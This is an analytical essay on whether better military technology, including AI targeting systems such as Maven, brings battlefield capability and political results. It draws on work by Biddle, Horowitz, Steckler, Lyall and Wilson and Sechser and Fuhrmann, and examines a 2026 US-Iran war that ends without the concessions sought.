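Biddle's work puts conditions on the premise that better technology raises capability, but does not refute it. In his theory, an unskilled army suffers from the enemy's weapons, and its own new weapons may still help it a little. But an army can weaken itself by buying weapons with money it would have spent on training. If cuts in training raised the exposed share of the well-trained army in the invented example from 5 to 20 per cent, its losses to the new weapon would rise from 2.5 to 10 per cent. The weapons it bought would have to offset those extra losses to leave it no weaker. Biddle warned in 1996 against accepting a less skilled military in return for faster modernization.

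### The two costs of adoption

Biddle mostly explains what happens once armies have their weapons. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains which armed forces manage to adopt a new way of fighting. He distinguishes the money that adoption costs from the organisational change it requires.

Adopting aircraft carriers took both money and organisational change. A navy had to pay for the ships and aircraft, learn to run a flight deck, and give pilots authority that battleship officers had held. Suicide bombing cost very little, but some long-established militant groups did not take it up because it did not fit how they were organised. Horowitz expects rich states to gain most when money is the main obstacle, but he thinks a younger or more flexible force can overtake a richer one when the main obstacle is organisational change. To avoid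 judging flexibility by results, he looks at such things as an organisation's age and how much it spends on experiments.

In a related argument about what he calls the innovation fallacy, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that a state must spread a technology through its forces to gain a transformative advantage, and that inventing it first is not enough. Both theories weaken the case for racing to have the most capable AI. Software is cheap to copy from one unit to another, so for many uses of AI, reorganising the forces is likely to be harder than paying for the technology, and a lead in research does little to make that reorganisation easier.

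### What cheaper prediction makes scarce

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) use economics to apply a similar idea to AI. They describe machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to estimate missing information, such as whether a shape in a drone's video is a missile launcher. When prediction becomes easier, the things it needs in order to be useful become more valuable. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, the main ones are good data and clear judgment. War often lacks both, so they expect AI to make people more important in war.

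Judgment here means deciding what matters and how much. Suppose a commander values destroying a launcher at 1 and counts hitting a civilian truck by mistake as a loss of 9. An attack is then worth making only if the chance that the object is a launcher is above 90 per cent, because at 90 per cent the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). A commander who counted the mistake as a loss of 1 would attack at anything above 50 per cent. If the software estimates the chance at 70 per cent, the first commander should hold fire and the second should attack. Better software would give them a more accurate estimate, but they would still have to decide how bad the mistake is.

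Easier prediction also gives people more such decisions to make. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an official's account of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. By that account, image recognition raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. If someone spent ten minutes checking each target, 100 targets would take two people a working day, and 5,000 would take more than a hundred people. A force that does not add those people has to check each target less carefully or leave many targets unused.

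### Systems that do more than predict

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Pentagon now has AI agents, as well as software that writes plans and computer code. ARI, a campaign group on AI policy, says the Pentagon created over 100,000 agents in the first five months of 2026. These systems still technically work by prediction, since a language model predicts what text should come next. But producing three ranked plans for a staff officer would have counted as judgment in 2021.

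Armed forces now need less of their own data for office work, because a unit can use a general language model without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. They still need a lot of it for machines that must move and fight. Steckler notes that the driverless-taxi company Waymo has data from over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and that nothing comparable exists for unfamiliar battlefields. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said its data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the fleet was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. An opponent can also supply misleading data on purpose, as US Marines did when they fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

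Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that AI makes good judgment more valuable, but armed forces may not respond by supplying more of it. An AI agent can apply a commander's values to thousands of targets, and can even suggest what the values should be. The technology does not force an army to keep people in charge of those values. An army that lets the software choose them has still accepted a judgment about how many mistakes are tolerable, perhaps without anyone noticing.

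The US military seems to be adopting AI faster than it is adding the staff and testing capacity needed to use it well. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose most advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. According to War on the Rocks, it did not expand its evaluation capacity, workforce or legal staff to match. ARI also says that hiring has fallen behind.

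AI can also replace a scarce skill instead of requiring more of it. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a good pilot went from 20 to 75 per cent and a poor one from 10 to 75, the software would erase the difference between them. An army with poor pilots would then gain more than one with good pilots, the opposite of what one would expect from Toyama and Biddle. Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between two forces therefore depends on which skills it replaces and whether the skills still needed, such as choosing targets and keeping units supplied, are equally scarce on both sides.

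### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to adopting military AI into eight overlapping categories. He used autonomous drones as his main case and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities.

| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples |
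|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image-recognition models small enough for a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the head of the Army's aviation centre opposed buying more drones if it took money from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone's airframe and another its explosive charge |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone |
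| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that avoiding Chinese parts makes drones 100 times more expensive |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy drone helicopter first flew in 2013 but could not begin operations until 2019 |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

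Most of these are organisational costs in Horowitz's sense. Congress gave the US military roughly $1 trillion for 2026, the most on record, but Steckler warns that more money without organisational change could lead the Pentagon to buy immature systems or more of the old ones.

Steckler's best evidence that organisation matters is the Army's experience with a drone called the Shadow. In Iraq in 2006, a brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its former commander says that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The unit had experimented constantly and chosen its aircraft to suit each mission. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent by putting Shadows in its helicopter squadrons. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, and busy helicopter crews had little attention to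 spare for it. Some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they went to war. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the same drone, while aviation units saw it as a liability.

The Army nevertheless continued the programme until 2025, by which time it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme. He blames a culture that rewarded officers for reporting success and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. The Shadow did not make the squadrons much weaker, because they could leave it behind, but the Army lost money and years that it could have spent on something better.

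The Pentagon made some of the same mistakes with Replicator, a programme it launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, compared with under $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. The units that received them got no new doctrine for using them.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep some of its bottlenecks. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent, and he thinks this kind of cut could endanger soldiers and make them trust AI less. He expects a major war to weaken most of the obstacles, but warns that by then it may be too late to build factories and retrain the force.

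The study may overstate how slowly AI will spread in general. Steckler calls autonomous drones one of the hardest cases, and software such as Maven has spread faster because nobody has to manufacture it in large numbers. Hardware can sometimes spread quickly too. SpektreWorks, a very small company, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. But this drone filled a familiar role, so we can learn little from its success about how quickly the Army could reorganise itself around autonomous weapons.

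### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly an attempt at organisational change. It would be the twelfth American combatant command, and the first new one since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times. Combatant commands normally direct forces in a region or for a particular task, but this one would also have some of the powers of a military service, including control over people, money and purchasing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Hegseth argued that civilian leaders can supply urgency, but only changes to the command structure will last.

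Parts of the plan address problems that Steckler describes. Each service will create new specialties and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, which might help if officers now avoid experiments for fear of harming their careers. Project Agincourt, the interim effort, is supposed to pair soldiers with entrepreneurs and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Money is unlikely to be the main constraint, since the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

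But putting one organisation in charge does not guarantee faster or better adoption. Steckler points out that the F-35 fighter has had a single joint office since 2001 and still suffered more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. The Shadow's history also suggests that a drone's value depends on the unit that uses it. A central command could buy drones faster and still send them to units that have no good use for them.

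Hegseth wants the command to start work by 1 October 2027, but Congress must approve it first. Senators had already proposed a similar command in a defence bill that was still pending when he announced the plan. He has not said who would lead it or how it would work with the services' own programmes, which will have to manage most of the adoption in the meantime.

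## Why superior force often fails to deliver political results

A government may not get what it wanted from a war even if its armed forces adopt new technology well. In 1965 the United States had about ten times as many people and military personnel as North Vietnam. Its troops usually won open battles against North Vietnamese units, but it withdrew in 1973 without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for.

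Vietnam was an asymmetric war, one between sides of very unequal material strength. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) counted the results of such wars since 1800. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of them, so strength clearly helps. But its share of wins fell steadily, from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth, while the weapons of strong states improved enormously.

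### Who has more at stake

Andrew Mack gave an influential explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). As Arreguín-Toft summarizes it, Mack argued that a gap in strength makes the weaker side more determined than the stronger one. The weaker side may cease to exist if it loses, so it will accept terrible losses. The stronger side would survive a defeat, so its people have less reason to keep supporting the war. When the war is delayed or suffers setbacks, voters in a democracy or rival elites in an authoritarian state press their leaders to stop. Mack called this weakness political vulnerability, and it can cause a state to lose a war even while its army is winning battles.

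A good exchange ratio may not be enough to outlast an opponent. Suppose a strong state kills ten enemy soldiers for each of its own dead. Its public will tolerate 2,000 deaths, while its opponent will fight on until it has lost 100,000. When the strong state reaches its limit, the opponent has lost only 20,000. The strong state needs a ratio of more than 50 to one to outlast it. Better weapons might provide that ratio, or might keep the state's own losses so low that its public hardly notices the war. So technology still matters in Mack's argument, but nobody can tell from the exchange ratio alone which side will give up first.

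Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care deeply about distant wars. Britain fought the South African War of 1899–1902 because its leaders believed that the safety of India, and so of the whole empire, depended on controlling the Cape. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. He adds that Mack's theory cannot explain why some asymmetric wars end before political pressure can build. Also, if a gap in strength were enough to produce a gap in resolve, the weaker side should have won about as often in 1820 as in 1970.

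That last objection is a serious problem for Mack's claim that resolve follows from relative strength. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that the more determined side often wins, because resolve may have changed for other reasons. Nationalism spread during the twentieth century and probably made people more willing to die to expel a foreign army.

### How the two sides' strategies interact

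Arreguín-Toft himself argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach attacks the enemy's ability to fight, mainly by destroying its armed forces. An indirect approach attacks its will to fight. Guerrillas use an indirect approach when they avoid pitched battles and wear an army down with small attacks. Strong states use one when they systematically break the laws of war, above all by targeting civilians. He calls this barbarism and counts some strategic bombing as an example.

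If both sides use the same approach, nothing protects the weaker side from the other's greater strength. If they use opposite approaches, the stronger side has trouble using its strength and the war drags on, which gives Mack's political vulnerability time to develop. In Arreguín-Toft's data, strong states won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches were opposite. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

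These rates depend on how he coded the wars. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the remaining ratio was at least five to one. That ratio was about 50 to one for the United States and North Vietnam. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side, so a 63 per cent success rate for the weaker side does not mean that it got everything it wanted. When strategies changed during a war, he generally used the final pair of strategies.

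This measure of power does not include weapons, so his results show that bigger states often fail to turn their size into victory. They are relevant to technology only because the bigger side usually had better weapons too. His coding is also somewhat circular. He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing was working. This made failing campaigns more likely to end up in a category he expected to fail.

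His theory also explains less of the historical trend than it seems to. The table shows the share of opposite-approach wars from his article, whose data end in 1998, beside the win rates from his later book, as given in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013).

| Period | Asymmetric wars won by the stronger side | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
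| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose by about 16 percentage points. The weaker side won 63 per cent of these wars and 24 per cent of the others, a difference of 39 points, so this change would have raised its overall success rate by only about 6 points (0.16 × 39). The actual rise was also 39 points. Most of it must have come from something else, unless many of the wars are misclassified. The percentages also imply that only 22 wars in two centuries involved opposite approaches, so classifying a few wars differently could change the result noticeably.

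The theory is more persuasive as an account of a single war. Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four overlapping contests. The United States bombed the North from 1965 to 1968 to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighters and missiles, and never considered changing its aims. American troops beat the North's regular units in large battles, so the North shifted more of its effort to guerrilla warfare. Against the guerrillas, the Americans relied heavily on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians and turned potential allies against them. They had more success with the Phoenix programme, which used intelligence to find and kill the guerrillas' leaders, though Arreguín-Toft classes it as a mild form of barbarism.

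By 1969, in his judgment, the United States had defeated the North militarily, but the North's leaders conceded nothing. They reduced the fighting, pulled some troops back and waited for American public opinion to force a withdrawal, which took another four years. France had a similar experience in Algeria. In 1957 French troops used torture to break the rebels' organisation in Algiers, but when the public learned of it, opposition grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria. Within about four years France had abandoned its claim to the country.

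### When more machines go with fewer victories

In Mack's and Arreguín-Toft's theories, better technology may not be enough to win, but it doesn't hurt an army's chances. Lyall and Wilson (2009) go further in *Rage Against the Machines*, claiming that tanks and other vehicles make modern armies less likely to defeat insurgents.

The study covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. To be included, a war needed at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side, and rebels who relied on guerrilla warfare. A state won if it destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. It drew if it granted some of the rebels' demands, and lost if it granted all or nearly all of them. By this measure, a state could win every battle and still lose, so the study is a good test of whether military capability brings political results.

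The great powers won nearly 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states' success rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent, so the decline was not limited to empires fighting far from home.

Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanized armies learn less about the people around them. Until the First World War, armies bought, requisitioned or stole most of their supplies locally. This was often brutal, but it forced soldiers to learn the local languages, rivalries and power relations. An army that knew who was helping the rebels could punish those people and reward others. A mechanized army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and lives on large, isolated bases. It also needs many of its soldiers to drive and maintain vehicles, which leaves fewer to walk through villages. As a result, it has more trouble telling insurgents from everyone else. If it then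 arrests or kills the wrong people, staying out of the rebellion is no safer than joining it, and joining may look like the better choice.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of tanks, armoured carriers and similar vehicles. They used figures from the year before each war, so that the fighting could not affect them. They then sorted the armies into four levels of mechanization. The least mechanized had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108. They could do this for 167 wars after 1917.

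Going from the lowest level to the highest cut a state's estimated chance of winning by half, after allowing for factors such as national power, terrain, type of government and foreign support for the rebels. The margin of error is very wide, from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 wars out of 32, while the others won 41 out of 103. National power, a combined measure of military and economic strength, was associated with victory before 1918 but had no clear relationship with it in the later period as a whole.

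However, mechanization alone accounted for very little of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.02). A state's estimated chance of winning fell by 87 per cent if the rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border, and by 59 per cent if the state was a foreign occupier. The disadvantage of occupiers appeared only after 1917, which fits the idea that nationalism had made people more determined to resist.

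### Two American divisions in Iraq

The statistics cannot show whether vehicles leave an army with less information, so Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296, mostly unarmoured | 1,690, armoured |
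| Helicopters | 161 | 96 |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169 by its task force of 35,000, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks on it a day | about 5 | the highest known rate of any US division |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st's foot patrols talked to residents and handed out the number of an anonymous telephone line. Tips to the division rose from none in an average week in May 2003 to about 150 by September and 370 by January, and it used them to raid particular houses and weapons stores. The 4th Infantry Division instead tried to impress people with displays of armour. The Army's inspector general concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The boundary between the two divisions cut the town of Sharqat in half, and the mayor asked for the 101st to take over both sides.

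The vehicles protected the soldiers inside them. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th, partly because it spent so much time on foot. A commander who wanted to keep casualties low would have had good reason to prefer the 4th's methods, even if they made the insurgency harder to defeat.

This comparison is suggestive, as Lyall and Wilson acknowledge, but it has serious weaknesses. The 4th was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home area, where many people had lost power and jobs when he fell. The 101st's area included many Kurds, who had more reason to welcome the Americans. The commanders also chose different methods, and another general might have ordered the 4th's crews out of their vehicles more often. One of the researchers had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and much of their evidence came from the 101st's own records. The more successful division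 also had more helicopters, which doesn't fit easily with their statistical finding that helicopters are associated with defeat.

Lyall and Wilson claim that a heavily mechanized state would have had a better chance of defeating insurgents with fewer vehicles. The vehicles would still increase what the army could destroy in an open battle, but they would make insurgents harder to find, which would reduce the state's chance of getting the political result it wanted. If their explanation is right, it refutes the claim that military technology always increases its user's power, which a well-equipped state's defeat alone could not do.

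### Replies to Lyall and Wilson

Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser developed the argument about information in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017). As Mehrl summarizes it in *Rage and the Machines?* (2023), an army without good information must either use force indiscriminately and lose public support or let many insurgents operate freely. Their work links mechanization to longer civil wars, but Mehrl treats it as a qualification of Lyall and Wilson's conclusion. He adds that some other researchers reject that conclusion outright, while others think the effect depends on how an army uses its vehicles, which is close to Biddle's argument that force employment determines a weapon's value.

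Mehrl studied deliberate killings of civilians in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2016. He reasoned that mechanization gives government forces worse information, which should make them kill more civilians. But it also gives them more fighting power, which should make them kill fewer, because people tend to side with whoever seems likely to win, and the government then has less need to terrorize them. Mechanization should affect rebels only by making them weaker relative to the government. As they weaken, they lose voluntary support and have more reason to use violence to get food, money and obedience.

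Mehrl's results fit this reasoning. He compared each conflict with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between conflicts, such as terrain. As an army went from no armoured vehicles to nearly five for every 100 soldiers, its killings of civilians did not clearly change, but killings of civilians by rebels rose by an estimated 190 a year in one version of the analysis and 590 in another. Mehrl concludes that the fighting power governments gain makes up, on the whole, for the information they lose, and that armoured vehicles are more useful against insurgents than Lyall and Wilson suggest.

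But Mehrl did not study who won. He found no clear effect on government killings, which could mean that two large effects cancelled out, that neither existed, or that the data were too imprecise to detect them. His finding about rebels is firmer, and it means that better equipment may weaken the rebels militarily while putting the people the government is supposed to protect in more danger.

*Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald 2013) traces the decline in victories to the political institutions of colonial rule, and challenges explanations based on the structure of armies or on the weapons and motivation of rebels. If MacDonald is right, armies may have started to lose more often because of the kind of government they were defending, and only by coincidence acquired vehicles at about the same time. This is a strong objection to comparing the periods before and after the First World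 War, because much besides military transport changed between them. It is weaker against comparisons within the later period. Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanized armies did worse than less mechanized armies fighting in the same decade, and that allowing for wars in newly independent states made no difference.

Another problem, which no reply has fully solved, is that armies may mechanize for reasons connected to the wars they lose. A government that expects a hard insurgency may buy armoured vehicles before it starts, and the vehicles would then seem to have caused the difficulty. Using figures from the year before the war does not prevent this. The helicopter finding is even more vulnerable, because Lyall and Wilson counted helicopters that states used during the war, and a state may send more of them because it is already losing.

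Lyall and Wilson have a partial answer. They found almost no relationship between mechanization and a country's national power or type of government. Some of the most mechanized armies belonged to poor countries such as Angola and Yemen. Lyall and Wilson argue that many governments bought tanks because the superpowers encouraged it or because modern armies were supposed to have them. To the extent that this is true, the purchases had little to do with the insurgencies that followed. Still, the countries the superpowers armed may have been fragile in ways the statistics didn't measure.

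Heavy mechanization has plausibly made some armies worse at fighting insurgents, but the evidence does not show how often or by how much. The case that superior equipment does not guarantee success is much stronger, because it requires only examples of well-armed states that failed, and there are many.

Military AI could make insurgents harder or easier to identify. Drones and ground robots remove even more soldiers from contact with local people, and residents will not confide in a machine. But software that analyses phone records and video might identify insurgents whom a foot patrol would miss. Lyall and Wilson, writing before modern AI, thought that no technology could replace what soldiers learned by talking to people. That may no longer be entirely true, but a willing informant can still tell soldiers things that a camera cannot record, such as who joined the rebels out of fear.

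### Deterring and compelling

The states discussed so far were trying to make someone give something up, but many governments want powerful weapons to prevent an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished these two aims in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something. Compellence, a word he coined, means making an opponent do something, such as withdraw from a province, hand over weapons or stop a war it has already begun.

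Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterred opponent only has to stay where it is, and can claim that it never meant to attack. One that gives in to a compellent threat has to change course in public, which is humiliating and may invite further demands. The threatening state also has to set a deadline and convince its opponent that complying will end the punishment. The American bombing of North Vietnam was an attempt at compellence. It hurt the North badly, but its leaders cared more about unifying the country than about stopping the bombs.

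A technology can therefore be very useful for deterrence but of little use for compellence. Comparing the two is difficult, however, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. A state that does not attack may have feared its rival's weapons, or it may never have intended to attack.

### What nuclear weapons can obtain

Nuclear weapons are an extreme test of whether military capability brings political results. No other weapon gives its owner so much power to destroy, so if destructive power alone could force concessions, nuclear states should be very good at getting them.

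In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could punish its opponent with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons offer neither advantage, because a state cannot easily use them to capture a city or province it hopes to keep, and using them over a minor dispute would do the state enormous political harm. Opponents know this, so they doubt the threat.

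In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), by contrast, Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. He argues that such crises are contests in taking risks. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but the state with more weapons expects to suffer somewhat less in one, so it will let a crisis become more dangerous before backing down. In Mack's terms, superiority would increase the stronger side's resolve instead of reducing it.

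The two findings conflict less than they seem. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with states that had no nuclear weapons, and counted only attempts at compellence. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, and in his data a state can succeed by keeping what it already has, which is closer to deterrence. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a state stand firm in a crisis without helping it take much from others.

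Both studies also have weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, and the state with more nuclear weapons often had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba when the United States had a much larger nuclear arsenal. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the area, and in return it promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann could count only actual threats. If a nuclear state's weaker neighbours give way before it has to threaten them, the data omit those successes and include only the hardest cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and found the same result, but no statistical method can fully account for demands that nobody had to make.

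On balance, Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better evidence on compellence, because they studied it separately and had many more cases. Their reasoning also applies to conventional weapons, except that a state risks far less by using drones and missiles than by using nuclear weapons, so threats to use them are easier to believe. Drones and missiles can also help a state hold or seize something directly. Ferguson suggests, for example, that enough AI-enabled drones might have kept the Strait of Hormuz open in the 2026 war with Iran. Forcing Iran's government to give up something that only it could hand over would have been much harder.

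## AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, the most advanced AI they had used in combat, to choose targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In early December the war was entering its tenth month, with no peace agreement and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz still far below normal. The war tests the premises about capability and political results.

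### What Maven did

Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone footage. The company Palantir has since turned it into a decision-support system that covers most of the steps between gathering intelligence and ordering a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used it.

Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Commanders could ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and the software ranked the entries by strategic importance. It identified the American unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a direction of attack and a weapon.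 After a strike, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Officers were still supposed to review every target before anyone ordered a strike. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets for such a review and check how each fitted the aims of the operation. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

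Maven had included Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, since late 2024. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking. One of the Post's sources said commanders could now make decisions in near-real time that used to take weeks of preparation. These accounts describe the combined system, so it is hard to tell how much Claude added to what Maven could already do.

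Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over the company's limits on their use. He gave the agencies six months to remove them, and the military kept using Claude in the meantime. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that in June a senior Pentagon official claimed American forces had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the strikes.

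### What the bombing achieved

On 8 April the White House announced that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The targets included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* gives the same total for American and Israeli forces together, so the White House count may include Israel's strikes.

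The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other leaders. Even critics of the campaign agree that it did great military damage. In *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026), retired US Air Force colonel Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute, write that the United States won control of the air over much of southern and western Iran. It also sank much of Iran's conventional navy and damaged its air defences, missiles and drones.

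American officials give AI some of the credit. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools let his officers make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called Maven's ability to handle a strike from start to finish "revolutionary". According to Klare, officials believe that choosing new targets so quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

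Faster targeting should help against targets that move. A target list prepared in ten minutes instead of a day can still be used against a missile launcher that stays in one place for an hour. Speed also makes it easier to hit many places at once. The Pentagon wanted its opening strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which would have been harder if the staff had needed weeks to revise the plan.

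But both men were describing programmes they were responsible for, and Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference. More importantly, nobody fought the same campaign without Maven, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the United States' stealth aircraft, precise missiles, excellent intelligence and help from Israel. The United States won control of the air over Iraq in 1991 without anything like Maven. Some of the 13,000 strikes would certainly have happened without it too, but there is not enough public evidence to estimate how many.

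The pace of the strikes suggests that by 2026 the supply of targets was no longer the main constraint. American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, far fewer than the 5,000 that Maven could process, according to the account Steckler cites. The comparison is loose, because processing a target is not the same as preparing a strike on it. But weapons were clearly scarce. Boot reports that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Army's entire stock of a newer missile, the PrSM, and that replacing them will take years.

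When missiles are scarce, how well Maven ranked targets matters more than how many it produced, because a longer list adds little, while a better ranking could direct each missile to where it does the most damage. Officials have publicly praised Maven's speed much more than they have explained its rankings.

Maven probably increased how much American forces could destroy, but by an unknown amount. So the war moderately supports the premise about capability.

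### The strait and the June deal

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow waterway between Iran and Oman. Iran closed it on 2 March, according to National Herald's *Iran's navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*. A ceasefire in early April stopped most of the bombing but did not reopen the strait. After direct talks in Islamabad failed, the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April.

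On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim deal that Pakistan had mediated. Arab News' *Iran tells US to honor Pakistan-brokered peace deal before expecting flexibility* reports that the two sides were to stop fighting at once, ease the restrictions on shipping and negotiate a full settlement within 60 days. The talks were to cover Iran's nuclear programme, sanctions and frozen Iranian money.

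The deal broke down over the wording of one clause. Iran had promised to use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through the strait without charge for 60 days. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) reports that Iran took this to mean it could manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls after the 60 days. The United States said the strait should be open to everyone without fees, as it had been before the war, and set up another route along Oman's coast. Iran attacked ships, and by 9 July the United States had completed two rounds of retaliatory strikes, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The deal formally expired in August.

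In September negotiators discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) cites diplomats who said neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. Qatar, one of the mediators, said the same day that contacts were continuing, according to International Business Times' *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*.

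Nine months of war brought the United States few of the concessions it wanted. Iran has the same system of government, now led by Khamenei's son. The bombing did not secure Iran's stock of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. AFP's *'Break the blockade'* reports that Iran refuses to discuss sending its highly enriched uranium abroad and will not admit UN inspectors to its damaged nuclear sites until the war ends. Even fully reopening the strait would only restore what the United States had before it attacked.

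### The position in early December

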